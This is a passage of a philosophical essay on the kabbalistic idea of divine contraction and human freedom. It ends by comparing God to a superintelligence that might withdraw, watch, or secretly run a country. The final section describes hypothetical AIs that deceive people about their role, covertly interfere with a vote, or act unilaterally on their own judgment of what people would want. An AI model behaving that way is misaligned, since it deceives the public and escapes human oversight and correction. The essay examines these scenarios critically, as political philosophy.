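This would be a good answer if Lebens had kept to it, but in his later papers he relies on truth "simpliciter", meaning truth without qualification. He and Goldschmidt write there that it is true in this sense that each of us is just an idea, and true only in God's imagination that we are minds. Segal can therefore ask whether it is true without qualification that anyone could have done otherwise. Lebens answers in *Is God a person?* that God grants us libertarian freedom on our side of the contraction, even if from a perspective beyond our grasp we are "not free at all". He thinks freedom on our side should be enough for us.

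Freedom within a story is enough for human choice only if being free in a story is a way of being free. Currie (2026), in *Is God's creation a fictional world?*, argues that authors invite readers to imagine that people exist but do not bring them into existence. If he is right, Shakespeare never made anyone who could choose, and God would have to do more than tell a story to make such a person. Currie adds that Lebens's view would make it hard to defend writing novels, because if characters really suffer in their stories, a novelist who gives one of them a terrible life is to blame for real suffering.

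This seems right as an objection to the comparison. God may be able to do what no novelist can, and give the people in his story minds of their own. Goldschmidt and Lebens describe a more moderate version of their view in which some of God's ideas do think and feel. But a character with a mind of its own is not much like Hamlet, so what is true of Hamlet's choices tells us little about that character's choices.

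Mullins thinks the story view takes away God's freedom along with everyone else's. God has his ideas by nature, including an idea of every possible world. If being one of God's ideas is enough to make something real, then everything possible is real and nothing could have been otherwise. Lebens therefore needs to distinguish having the idea of a story from telling it. The distinction is plausible enough, since a novelist may think of twenty plots and write one. But then telling has to add something to the idea, and defenders of the view still have to explain what it adds.

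### Unbelievers in God's story

Lebens also uses the story view against Schellenberg's argument from divine hiddenness, which is an argument for atheism. Schellenberg reasons that a perfectly loving God would always be open to a relationship with every person, and that nobody can have a relationship with a God they don't believe in. If such a God existed, the only unbelievers would be people who resisted belief. But some people fail to believe without resisting, perhaps because they grew up where nobody had the idea of such a God. Schellenberg concludes that there is no perfectly loving God, and therefore no God, because he takes perfect love to be part of what it means to be God.

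Lebens answers that Schellenberg's argument fails because its premises are not all true at either level. In the story there are honest unbelievers, but God has limited his perfections to make a world, so he is not perfectly loving. Outside the story God may be perfectly loving, but there are no unbelievers, only his ideas of them.

Schellenberg could reply that a God whose love is slightly less than perfect would still want to be available to people. Lebens says such a God might hide for reasons that would not persuade a perfect God, such as giving people more freedom or letting their longing for him grow. He adds that the story view is so strange that God could hardly expect everyone to believe it.

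This answer has serious drawbacks. Believers pray to the God who hears them, and on this account that God is the character in the story, who does not love them perfectly. The perfect God is outside the story, where he has nobody to relate to. Schellenberg might feel that this concedes most of his argument. Lebens points out that a literal contraction would also block the argument, since God might then have really given up perfect love. And if unbelievers do not count outside the story because they are only ideas, then people who make free choices do not count there either.

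### The lost purse

Suppose the purse that the woman finds contains four hundred dollars and a card with the owner's address. She is behind on her rent. She stands at the bus stop for a minute with the money in her hand, then puts it back and takes the purse to the address. During that minute, she feels that she could either keep the money or return it. She would feel the same on each of the three accounts below, so she cannot tell from the feeling which account is true.

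| | Literal reading | Chabad | Author account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps her in existence? | God, through the light in the space he left | God, present in her and speaking her into being | God, by imagining her |
| How does God know what she does? | By watching over a world he has left | By knowing himself | By deciding it |
| Could she have kept the purse? | Yes, if God only watches | Yes, according to Shneur Zalman | In the story yes, outside it no |

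On the literal reading, the woman at the bus stop is someone other than God, but that does not settle whether she could have kept the money. If Ricchi's God already knows that she will return it, it is not obvious how she could do anything else. Maimonides said that God's knowledge, unlike a person's, does not make what he knows necessary. Gersonides, a fourteenth-century French philosopher, objected that nobody would then understand what "knowledge" means when applied to God. According to Lebens, the present-day philosopher William Hasker holds instead that God left part of the future for people to shape, so there is not yet anything about her decision for God to know.

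Abraham seems to agree with Hasker. In an online exchange, he does not object when a questioner attributes to him the view that God lacks this knowledge. In *Tzimtzum Literally Understood*, he says that God willingly constricted himself to give people free choice, but he treats this as separate from the question of whether God is present where people are. So even a firm literalist bases the woman's freedom on God's decision to leave the matter to her, not on the empty space.

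God's distance might make the woman's freedom harder to explain. Segal (2021), in *Dependence, Transcendence, and Creaturely Freedom*, argues that three beliefs Maimonides held cannot all be true: that the universe depends on God for its existence in some way deeper than cause and effect, that it is wholly distinct from God, and that some creature could have done otherwise. If he is right, a literalist who believes in the woman's choice has to say that she depends on God only as an effect depends on its cause, perhaps as a lamp depends on a distant power station. Ricchi's residue would fit this kind of dependence. Someone who also believes in her choice but thinks her dependence goes deeper has a reason to agree with Chabad that she is not wholly outside God. This goes against the usual assumption that creatures need distance from God to be free. It does not prove that Chabad can preserve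 her choice, because deep dependence and free choice might conflict even if she is not wholly distinct from God.

Suppose a woman picks up four hundred dollars that belong to someone else. For Shneur Zalman, God's speech sustains her hand whether she keeps the money or puts it back. If she keeps it, she is a thief, even though God had decreed that the owner would lose four hundred dollars. Shneur Zalman cannot explain her responsibility by comparing God's speech to an electric current, which powers a radio whatever station the listener picks, because he thinks that God's speech reaches each creature in a form made for it alone. So either God's speech determines which way her hand moves, and she could not have done otherwise, or she determines it, and something in what God sustains depends on her. The second answer preserves her choice, but it is difficult for Shneur Zalman because he also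 holds that creatures add nothing to God's knowledge, which is one with God. Chaim of Volozhin's distinction between God's side and ours would not settle the matter, because he forbids anyone to ask how the two fit together.

On the author account, God knows what the woman will do because he makes it up. Within the story, she could have kept the money, the owner is right to thank her, and God may reward her for returning it. Outside the story, God made the only decision when he imagined her walking to the address. He could perhaps have imagined her going home with the money instead. If "she could have done otherwise" means only that outside the story, then the freedom belongs to God, and he has only imagined the woman as having it.

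## Nachman of Breslov: a space both empty of God and full of God

Nachman of Breslov (1772–1810), a Hasidic master in Ukraine and a great-grandson of the Baal Shem Tov, taught that God is both absent from the vacated space and present in it. He based a lesson about religious doubt on this idea, lesson 64 in the first part of *Likutei Moharan*, his collected teachings. He knew doubters personally. *Through the Void* (Magid 1995) reports that when Nachman moved to Uman, a town known for its Jewish heretics, he first stayed with a prominent follower of the Jewish Enlightenment rather than with the local rabbi. Traditional interpreters say he was rescuing the heretics' souls, but Mendel Piekarz, a historian of the Breslov movement, thought Nachman was infatuated with heresy.

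### Two arguments about one space

In Nachman's retelling of Vital's story, God contracted because he wanted to show compassion and needed a world to show it to.

In the translation in Sefaria's *Shever*, Nachman then argues that God must be absent from the space, because otherwise it would not be vacated, and there would be only Ein Sof and no room for a world. He also argues that God must be there, because nothing can exist without his life-force. Nachman says that people have to affirm both "existence and nonexistence" of the space, and that nobody will understand how both can be true until "the Future", the time of redemption.

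Shneur Zalman would have rejected the first argument, since he thought God could make room by hiding. Ricchi would have rejected the second, at least as an argument about God's essence, since he thought a residue of light was enough to sustain a world. Nachman does not mention the residue. His paradox depends on accepting one premise from each side, and anyone who rejects either one can avoid the paradox.

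For Nachman the space is also permanent and still surrounds the created world. He reads the Zohar's two phrases to mean that God "fills" the worlds inside the space and "surrounds" the space from outside, and the emptiness in between keeps everything from becoming one again. Magid writes that, as far as he knows, only Nachman has the idea of a void that remains after creation. That may be a little too strong, because in one of Vital's versions a gap remains between the inner and outer light for the same reason. Unlike Vital, though, Nachman traces people's doubts to the gap.

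### Doubts with answers and doubts without

Nachman thinks that some heresy comes from the breaking of the vessels. He calls its source "external wisdom", meaning secular learning, and compares it to the body's waste, such as nails, hair and sweat. But holy sparks and letters fell along with the shards of the vessels, so a person who has fallen into this heresy can find both God and an answer in it. Nachman relies on both meanings of the Hebrew word *teshuvah*, "answer" and "return". Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The 'Empty Space' (Part 1)* points out that the person finds God first and then the answer. Smokler, in *Holy Doubt*, wonders whether scientific data that trouble believers might belong in this category of heresy.

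Other heresy comes from the vacated space itself. Nobody can answer this heresy, because God is not there to be found. Nachman applies a verse from Proverbs to it: "None that go to her return." Smokler, drawing on a study by Alon Goshen-Gottstein, includes among its questions whether God exists, whether the world was created or has always existed, and why there is evil.

Yet Nachman also says that these questions are not wise at all. He compares them to a false argument about a page of Talmud that sounds brilliant only because nobody present is learned enough to refute it. Yeshivat Har Etzion concludes that he means both good questions without answers and pseudo-questions. The questions rest on the assumption that God is absent, which human beings cannot help making even though it is false.

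Nachman writes that in truth there surely is an answer to the questions from the void, and he wants believers to treat these questions as pupils might treat a well-known algebraic trick that seems to prove that 1 equals 2. The proof divides by zero, and pupils who have never heard of the rule against this can check every line and find nothing wrong. They are still right to reject the proof, because they know that 1 is not 2. But they can confirm this by counting apples, while a mother who asks why God let her child die has nothing similar to check. If she does not already believe that there is an answer, the comparison gives her no reason to.

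Nachman has a better explanation of why nobody can find the answer. In his view, finding it would mean finding God in the vacated space. The space would then not be empty, and there could be no world and nobody to ask the question.

Nachman gives no clear test for telling the two kinds of doubt apart. Someone troubled by the age of fossils may decide that the question comes from the void and avoid it, even though a good teacher would have resolved it in a few evenings.

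### Silence

God created by speaking, and Nachman says that letters set the limits of each thing. The vacated space has no speech, or even wordless thought, so the right response to questions from there is to believe and be silent. His example is a story from the Talmud. Moses has a vision of Rabbi Akiva, the second-century teacher, and sees people weighing out Akiva's flesh in the market after his execution. Moses asks, "Is this the Torah, and is this its reward?" God tells him to be silent, because "thus has it arisen in thought". Nachman takes this to mean that the matter belongs to a level above speech, where no words can answer it.

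The story fits his advice about silence better than his low opinion of the questions. Moses is protesting against an injustice, and God's reply doesn't treat the protest as a mistake. Silence can be a good response to such a death, because explanations don't help a mourner, but choosing silence is different from being told to be quiet.

Nachman tells ordinary people to keep away from these questions. He derives the name "Hebrews" (*Ivrim*) from a verb for passing over, because Jews pass over the void by faith. Only a tzaddik (righteous leader) who resembles the tongue-tied Moses may study the questions, and he must do so to raise the souls that have sunk into the void.

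It is not obvious how the tzaddik can help the fallen without an answer. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Silence (Part IV)* suggests that he may set an example, as someone who doesn't understand either and believes anyway. Or his silence may bring them into real contact with the God who surrounds the void. Later in the lesson, Nachman says that the tzaddik raises the souls with a melody. In *The Empty Void*, an abridged English version, he explains that every wisdom has its own tune, even atheism, and that the tune of the highest faith is above them all. This fits the second suggestion better, since Nachman credits the rescue to the melody and not to anything the fallen learn from it.

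Two modern Israeli rabbis have used the lesson more freely. Menachem Froman, whom Sefaria quotes, would let into the void anyone who does not wait for answers, and keep out people whose faith depends on having them. Shagar (Shimon Gershon Rosenberg) applied Nachman's silence to his own values, which he could not prove to people with different ones. "At some point, I will stop asking," he wrote, because the answer no longer concerned him. He included values he would die for or even kill for, though he called killing the most difficult case. That stretches the lesson too far, because Moses could do nothing more for Akiva, while a man about to kill for a value he cannot justify still has time to ask whether he should.

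### Scholars who make room by disagreeing

In the fourth section of the lesson, Nachman says that disputes between Torah scholars resemble the creation of the world. If the scholars all agreed, there would be no room for anything new. When they disagree, each pulls away to his own side, as God drew the light to the sides, and a vacated space opens between them. Their words then create a world in that space, as God's words did.

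Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Disputes V* stresses that creation happens through the words of the dispute, not the words that settle it. A dispute about the Hanukkah lights shows how this might work. The school of Shammai lit eight lights on the first night and one fewer each night after, while the school of Hillel began with one and added one each night. A student who hears both sides can ask whether the lights stand for the days still to come or the days already past. If everyone had always added a light, he might never have thought to ask. The law follows Hillel, but the student can still think about the question.

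Nachman makes similar claims elsewhere. He taught that trade depends on a difference of wills, because the seller wants to sell what the buyer wants to buy, and that it will stop when there is universal peace. He also said that people who oppose a man help him, just as the ground helps a seed grow by parting a little to make room for it. Scholars sometimes have to make room in their own minds. Nachman knew of one who had read so much that his memory of it kept him from producing a new idea. His advice, in Yeshivat Har Etzion's *"Tzimtzum" in the Teachings of Rav Nachman*, was to make oneself "as one who does not know".

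Nachman warns the scholars to say only as much as creation needs, because too much talk produces husks, just as too much light broke the vessels. In support, he cites a man in the Mishnah who grew up "between the Sages" and found nothing better than silence. He takes "between" to mean the space their disagreement opened.

This praise of speech seems to contradict the silence he demanded earlier. Yeshivat Har Etzion answers that in the earlier sections people face a void God made, whereas here the scholars act with God and make one themselves. The answer is sound, but it also shows a limit to the comparison between the scholars and God. God makes his space alone and decides how long it lasts, while two scholars arguing as equals don't give each other permission to differ. Either can end the dispute by changing his own mind, but he cannot change the other's mind for him.

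### How empty is the space?

Nachman's followers have usually said that God is only hidden in the space. Nachman of Cheryn, an early commentator on the lesson, wrote that God is so well concealed there that the space is like an empty void. *Breslov Kabbalah*, based on a book by Chaim Kramer, likewise warns against taking the withdrawal literally and says that God hid so that people could have free will.

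Magid thinks that the commentator's reading differs sharply from the lesson. Most early Hasidic masters treated God's absence as an illusion to overcome. Nachman thought it dangerous to believe in the absence, but he would not call it an illusion. On Magid's account, he had little interest in whether the cosmic void was really empty and cared instead about what happens to a person who looks for God and finds a world without him. Smokler quotes Magid's phrase for this, "the presence of God's absence". Such a person may suspect that God was never there, which is worse than missing a God he still believes in.

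Eliezer Schweid, a historian of Jewish thought, saw an even starker absence in Nachman's stories, a "full-blown severance from God". Magid replies that this makes Nachman too pessimistic, since he did claim to get through the void by faith. A Yeshivat Har Etzion lecture compares ordinary doubt to that of a woman whose captive husband occasionally sends signs of life, and doubt from the void to the situation of a woman whose husband has been killed. In the next lecture, *The 'Empty Space' (2)*, the second husband is alive but sometimes packs his things and leaves the house. This version is closer to Nachman, who believed that God still surrounds the space.

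Nachman's wording gives the commentator some support. He adds "so to speak" when he says that God is absent, but writes "the actual truth" when he says that God is present. If he had thought both statements equally true, he probably would not have qualified only one. But he must have meant more than concealment, because God is also concealed in the heresies that come from the broken vessels, and a person who searches there can find him. If God were merely concealed in the void, a long enough search would find him there too, and every doubt would have an answer. The lesson makes most sense if Nachman believed that God is in the void but that no search can reach him there.

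### Is the paradox a position?

Nachman expects people to understand one day how God can be both present and absent, so he must think that the contradiction is only apparent. If he meant that God is present and absent in exactly the same sense, he contradicted himself, and there would be nothing for anyone to believe. Physicists were in a similar situation around 1910, when some experiments showed light behaving as a wave and others suggested that it came in particles. They could not explain how both were possible, but they would have been wrong to discard either result just to remove the conflict.

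The physicists, however, had experiments to support each half. Nachman has two arguments, and serious kabbalists rejected a premise of each. His paradox will therefore mainly persuade people who find both premises hard to give up, perhaps because they have felt God's presence while praying and have also felt God's absence at a grave.

Nachman mostly declines to choose between describing the space as empty of God and describing it as full of God. But he denies that anyone can now explain it, whether by saying that God left it or by saying that God is hiding in it. Chaim of Volozhin also discouraged inquiry, but he said which description is true from God's side and which from ours.

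Nachman's teachings allow different readings. According to Kavvanah's *Rabbi Shagar* (2017), Shagar took from Nachman that people must live with both God's absence and his presence without reconciling them. The American scholar Arthur Green started from the same teachings and concluded that people have lost touch with the God of the past and now know God as a voice within themselves.

### Freedom to doubt

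Nachman's stated reason for creation in this lesson is compassion, not free choice. *The Torah of the Void*, a verse adaptation by Zalman Schachter-Shalomi, adds free will. It cites Akiva's saying that everything is foreseen and freedom is given, and adds that only "a fool of the void" would ask how both can be true. The Hebrew text has no such remark. The question would fit the void, since it has no generally accepted answer, but Gersonides, a serious philosopher, did ask it.

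The lesson does imply another kind of freedom, because no proof can force anyone to believe in God if no inquiry can find him in the void. Nor can a proof force a believer to give him up, if Nachman is right that the objections rest on a mistake. In Chabad, doubt is partly a lack of training, since a person can learn to see past the screen that hides God. For Nachman, even a very learned person may have a doubt that learning will not remove.

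An open question does not by itself give a person libertarian choice. The evidence may leave the question open while her upbringing or grief settles her answer, so she may not have been able to answer differently. Nachman also did not want most people to use the freedom the void gave them, and he told them to hurry past it without looking in. But he could not prove to them that God was there, so they still had to decide whether to trust Nachman.

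## Would the room left by a superintelligence be free?

Few writers seem to have applied tzimtzum to artificial intelligence, and most of them use it as a loose image. For example, Shimon Rosenberg, who shares a name with the rabbi known as Shagar, treats the contraction in *The Generative Limit* as a model for protocol design, where engineers decide how much a channel should carry. The image is apt enough, but a data channel has no inhabitants whose freedom could be at stake.

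A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at almost everything. Writers on the subject have argued about whether people's choices would still be their own if such an AI could run the world but held back, or ran it without anyone noticing. This question is closer to the old one about divine contraction.

### A voice from heaven

The closest thing to a direct debate is in a Vox article from December 2025, Sigal Samuel's *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI’s biggest problem*. It begins with a Talmudic story in which Rabbi Eliezer, outvoted on a point of law, makes a carob tree uproot itself and a stream run backward. A voice from heaven then announces that he is right. Rabbi Yoshua answers that the Torah is not in heaven, and the majority's ruling stands. Samuel put the story to two men who share the rabbis' names, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yoshua Bengio.

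Yudkowsky, best known for arguing that AI is going to kill everyone, still wants a superintelligence once people know how to build one safely. It would follow what he calls coherent extrapolated volition, working out what every living person would want if they knew everything the machine knew, and acting on that. If most people would, on those terms, want a certain laboratory in North Korea destroyed, Yudkowsky thinks the machine should destroy it, perhaps without telling anyone. The ethical course might be to act as "the silent divine intervention", because then nobody would have to decide whether to obey a voice that knows better.

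That avoids the difficulty in the story by removing the voice. But Rabbi Yoshua could overrule the voice only because he heard it. If God had quietly changed the sages' votes, they would have had nothing to overrule.

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, sides with the ancient Yoshua. He told Samuel that human values come from emotion and empathy as well as reason, so even a godlike intelligence could not decide for people what they want. Of Yudkowsky's proposal he said, "I'm not willing to let go of that sovereignty." His refusal is stronger than his argument about values, since Yudkowsky's machine is supposed to take people's emotions into account and could perhaps find out what they want. Knowing what people want is still different from deciding it for them. If a man's wife knows he will order the fish and orders it before he arrives, he gets the dinner he would have picked without having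 made the choice himself.

The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a better reason to doubt that a machine could always work out the answer. She has written about "hard choices", in which no option is best. Samuel gives the example of a woman who wants to be both a nun and a mother. Neither life is better by a common measure, so the woman has no right answer to discover and has to commit to one life. Chang wants an AI to decline to answer in such cases and hand the choice back. If Chang is right, there is no answer to extrapolate until the woman has chosen. This limits Yudkowsky's proposal but doesn't refute it, because the laboratory may not be a hard choice of this kind.

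Samuel also cites John Hick, an English philosopher of religion, who wrote of an "epistemic distance" between God and human beings. Hick thought God stays out of human affairs to some extent because people could not otherwise develop agency and moral character. Hick's God leaves some things for people to do, whereas Yudkowsky's machine secretly does them itself, though the two might look the same to people, who hear nothing from either.

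*Alignment is the problem of God's love*, a 2023 post on the blog interfluidity, takes the hiding further by imagining a "quiet shepherd", an AI that already runs the world for people's benefit and maintains even the fossil record as part of its cover. Should people call it aligned, meaning that it does what is good for them, or condemn it as a deceiver?

### The kindly master

The answer depends partly on what freedom is. On one common view, people are free to the extent that nobody obstructs their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this view with the example of slaves whose well-meaning master has a legal right to whip them whenever he likes but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is non-interference, these slaves have a good deal of it, which many people find hard to believe.

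Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, has spent decades working out what the slaves lack. He takes his idea of freedom from the Romans, for whom being free meant having no "boss", as he told Persuasion in an interview. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) starts from a person choosing among several options. Someone interferes with the choice by removing an option, replacing it (for example by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone dominates the choice by having the power to interfere more or less at will, even if they never use it. An employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions may let her say what she likes at election time, but Pettit does not count this as freedom because she speaks with the employer's permission.

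Deception counts as interference on this account, so the quiet shepherd interferes with people just by faking the fossils, at least where their choices depend on what they believe about the world. Pettit also holds that someone can dominate people without their knowing it. If a woman learns that a stranger had complete power over her last year, she learns that she was less free than she thought. But whoever has the power must know about it, as a superintelligence presumably would, because someone who has no idea that they could interfere is not really able to.

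Power over others is not always domination. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who may thank you for locking up the drinks cupboard. Yudkowsky's machine would differ from the friend with the key, although he might compare the two because the machine would do only what most people would want on reflection. The alcoholic can ask for the key back, but people could not make a similar request of a machine that acts on wishes they have not yet formed and does not tell them what it has done.

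Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, objects that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. To escape domination by the government, the people need the power to resist it, but that power also lets them dominate any one of their neighbours. If so, everyone already lives under domination, and a superintelligence that held back would only add to it. The objection makes it doubtful that anyone is completely undominated, but it doesn't make the kindly master harmless. A million people have to act together to turn on a neighbour, and some of them may be that neighbour's friends, whereas a machine would not need anyone's agreement. Pettit himself asks only for enough protection that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

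Niko Kolodny, whose rival account Pettit's paper discusses, thinks the deeper complaint is about inferiority, or "subordination". Besides unequal power, this requires that the stronger person use or welcome the advantage, or that the weaker submit to it, so the stronger can presumably end the subordination by refusing to use or endorse the power. Kolodny also holds that only natural persons can be in this relationship. A machine that holds back would be much less objectionable on his account than on Pettit's, and that seems partly right, because a machine might feel none of the contempt that makes masters hateful. But the people it left alone would still depend on its decision to do so.

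### Does God dominate people?

In *Divine domination*, Alimi (2025) applies Pettit's account to God. In the Bible, Job loses his children, property and health, and complains that he cannot get a fair trial because his accuser is also his judge. Alimi develops this complaint into an argument that God dominates people, because he can interfere with them at will and they can neither resist him nor leave his jurisdiction. Since domination is unjust, Alimi concludes that the relationship between God and human beings is unjust, even if God never harms anyone.

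Believers may answer that God is good and could never misuse his power. Alimi replies that a master's kindness doesn't free his slaves, since only an outside check on his power could free them. A good God might also sacrifice one person's interests to a greater good, for reasons nobody can understand. Belief in his goodness makes protest harder, because a conscientious person cannot accuse a perfect being of injustice.

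Another answer is that God is more like a parent. Alimi points out that laws and institutions restrain parents, and that a relationship can benefit the weaker party and still be unjust. For example, a man in the American South before the Civil War might find an abandoned black child and keep her as a slave. If he treated her gently and any other master would be crueller, he would have given her the best life she could reasonably hope for, but she would still be his slave.

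A believer has a better reply than Alimi allows. Living under a master is bad partly because his mood might change, and a God who is good by nature has no such moods. Alimi is right that such a God might still act against someone's interests, but he would do so for a good reason rather than on a whim. This reply works only if God's goodness is certain.

Alimi suggests that God might solve the problem by giving people the power to block his interference. In Ricchi's account, the contraction gives people a place to live but not this power, because God still supervises the space he leaves and can cancel the contraction whenever he likes. It is hard to see how an all-powerful being could give anyone a veto that he could not take back.

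### Losing influence without a master

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies Pettit's theory to a superintelligence with a limited role in government. Central banks already make decisions that voters don't control, but legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. A right to override a superintelligence would be worth little if people could not in practice exercise it against something so much more capable. Republican theorists such as Pettit usually respond to domination by reforming an institution. Rost thinks that remedy fails here because the domination comes from the gap in ability. Pettit's theory assumes that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and Rost concludes that this case needs new theory.

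A gap in capability is not quite enough for domination, though, since a brilliant prisoner in a locked cell does not dominate the guards. Rost's machine dominates because it is both far more capable and already in a position of authority. A machine without that authority would first have to gain it, which may be possible but is a separate claim.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, makes a claim of that kind in *Control Inversion* (2025). He says that to have meaningful control of an AI, people must be able to understand it, change its goals, set limits to its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He argues that with a superintelligence all this is essentially out of reach, even if the machine shares human values perfectly. He compares people to a chief executive who experiences only about a week for every year that passes at the company. Even if the staff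 are loyal, most decisions will have been made long before the chief executive hears of them.

Loyal staff could stop and wait for the boss's signature. That would give the boss some control but slow the work enormously, and Aguirre answers that firms and countries racing one another would not accept the delay. So his case rests partly on competition, not only on how clever the machine is.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence even if no machine tried to take it. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and cooperate. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can become more independent of them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, the same might happen to other governments. Voting could continue, but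 a government with an automated army would no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critical response to such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a fair objection about whether and when the whole process would happen. It weakens the claim about governments less, because the oil states show that a government can need its citizens less even without AI.

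The people in this scenario may not be dominated in Pettit's sense, which requires an agent that knows it can interfere. Instead, there may just be many firms and ministries, each replacing staff with something cheaper. So even if a superintelligence kept out of a country's affairs completely, the citizens could still lose their say in them.

### A promise to stay out of politics

The following case is invented, and none of these writers discusses it. The verdicts on it come from applying Pettit's definitions to the different readings of the contraction.

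A country of five million people is about to vote on a dam that would supply a fifth of the country's electricity and flood a valley where three thousand people live. A superintelligence thinks the dam is a mistake, but it has promised to stay out of the country's politics. That promise could mean at least four things.

| What the machine does | Does it interfere with the vote? | Does it dominate the voters? | What can the voters know? |
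|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves and keeps no means of return | No | No, if it really can't come back | That it has gone, if they can check |
| Leaves, but watches and can step in | Not while it keeps its promise | Yes | That it is watching, if it tells them |
| Runs power, medicine and information unseen | Yes, if it slants what they read | Yes | Nothing about its role |
| Allows the vote but secures the outcome | Yes, if they vote the wrong way | Yes | Only the count, not what will come of it |

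In the first arrangement, the machine deletes every copy of itself in the country, gives up its passwords and lets engineers cut the connections it could use to return. Suppose it correctly predicted before leaving that 54 per cent would vote for the dam. The prediction doesn't make the voters less free, any more than an accurate opinion poll would. To dominate them, the machine would also need some power to act on its prediction. It may have left behind things that will affect the vote, such as laws it drafted and engineers it trained, but like a dead lawgiver, it can no longer change its mind and interfere.

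The hard part is making sure the superintelligence can't come back. Something that clever might find a way in that nobody thought of, and voters may be unable to tell whether it has left or only says it has. Pettit's definition helps a little, because it requires the power to be available more or less at will. If returning would take the machine ten years and other people could stop it, it no longer has that power over the voters.

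The second arrangement is the closest to Ricchi's God, who is absent but whose providence remains intact. Nobody interferes with the vote, so it is free on the non-interference view. But the energy minister has heard that the machine dislikes dams. Although it has made no threats, she halves the dam's planned height to be safe, and the voters never consider the full plan. Hamilton makes the same point about a slave, who will probably fit his behaviour to his master's interests without being ordered to. If the machine watched in secret, the minister would have no reason to censor herself, but on Pettit's account the machine would still dominate the country.

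A power to intervene need not be domination if the people it affects control it. A fire brigade can break down anyone's door, but it doesn't dominate residents, because courts can punish firefighters who abuse that power. The country could likewise pass a law that the machine may act only when parliament asks. This would help only if courts could enforce the law, since otherwise voters would still depend on the machine choosing to obey it.

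Some voters might still prefer this arrangement to the first, because people can suffer harms other than domination. If the voters build the dam and it starts to crack, they will want something that can step in to protect the three thousand people who live in the valley.

In the third arrangement, the machine keeps its promise to the letter and never tampers with a ballot. But it chooses which article comes up first when someone looks up the dam, and whether the lights stay on in the week before the vote. If it buries a report on the dam's safety, it misrepresents an option, which Pettit counts as interference. If it is scrupulously honest, it may not interfere at all, but it could start at any moment without being caught.

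Here the promise means very little, because the vote is about electricity and the machine runs the electricity supply. Rost lists three ways a superintelligence's role would tend to grow: blurred boundaries like this one, crises, and legislators who keep handing over more because the machine does everything so well. Chabad teachers could say that God has to hide what sustains the world, since creatures who saw it would dissolve into him. That reason doesn't apply to the machine, because voters would still exist if they learned that it ran the power stations.

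The fourth arrangement resembles Luzzatto's account of history, in which God has fixed the end and people choose the way to it. How free people are in this arrangement depends largely on how much the machine has fixed. Suppose it has decided only that nobody in the country will freeze in winter. The voters can build the dam, or put up wind turbines, or save the valley and wear thicker jumpers. They have a real choice, though the machine set the limits of that choice and could change them next year.

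Now suppose the machine has decided that the dam will never be built. The voters approve it. A lender pulls out, then the contractor goes bankrupt, and after six years the government gives up. Here the machine has plainly interfered. If the voters had rejected the dam, the machine would have done nothing, and there would have been no interference for an investigator to find. Even so, the voters would not have had the choice they thought they had. An option in Pettit's sense is something the person can bring about or not, and they could never have brought about a dam. Their votes would still show what they cared about, and a man who voted to drown the valley out of spite would still have reason to be ashamed.

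### Where the comparison with God fails

A superintelligence doesn't keep people in existence, so neither Shneur Zalman's argument from continuous creation nor Nachman's reason for placing God in the vacated space applies to it. If it leaves, the power may fail and patients may die, but the country will still exist, and people can learn to run their own power stations. The puzzle of how God could sustain a thief's hand without deciding which way it moves doesn't arise either.

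Ergas's objection that only bodies can withdraw also does not apply to a superintelligence, which would run on chips in particular buildings. Such a machine could actually withdraw, so the literal reading is much easier to make sense of for it than for God. Because it would not be all-powerful, it might even be able to do what Alimi asks of God and give people a veto that it could not take back.

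A machine's knowledge is separate from what it knows, so Shneur Zalman's argument from God's knowledge to his presence doesn't apply to it. A machine learns about a voter from cameras, purchases and messages, and its model of her is stored somewhere else. It can know her without being present, and people can reduce what it knows by taking down the cameras. Its forecasts can also be wrong, so it doesn't raise the old problem of how anyone could do other than what God already knows they will do. The more practical problem is that a machine, unlike an all-powerful God, might need information about people to control them, so what it knows about the voters is part of its power over them.

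Most believers consider goodness part of what they mean by God, but whether a machine is good depends on whether its makers succeeded. People who suffer in Luzzatto's world can trust that the end will be good because God has chosen it. People who suffer under a machine's plan have no such reason for trust, and should probably count their suffering as evidence that something has gone wrong with it. The believer's best reply to Alimi doesn't work for a machine either, since its values might change or might never have been what they seemed. But Luzzatto's reason for holding back does not depend on who does it. If people gain something by managing for themselves, that is a reason for a machine to let them, as it is for a swimming teacher.

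Unlike God, a machine may also have an owner, and a company might order its machine back into the country the week before the vote. Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no will, and that government by algorithm might even reduce domination. They add that this would not hold if the algorithm simply passed on its creators' will. A superintelligence that makes promises and has opinions about dams seems to have a will of its own. If it does not, the voters should ask whether the company is dominating them through it.

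Aguirre warned in an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*, that advanced AI would probably concentrate power in a few private interests that do not answer to the public. James O'Sullivan goes further in Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, arguing that predictions of godlike AI draw attention away from the people who hold power over AI now. That is a good reason to be wary of comparing a machine with God at all, since people who ask whether the machine has truly withdrawn may forget to ask who pays to run it.

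In *Control Inversion*, however, Aguirre argues that whoever builds a superintelligence would not control it for long, if at all. If he is right, a promise from the company would soon be worthless. But if the company kept control, the machine's promise would be worthless unless the company made one too. The people in the valley cannot tell in advance who will be in control, so they would need promises from both and some way of enforcing them.
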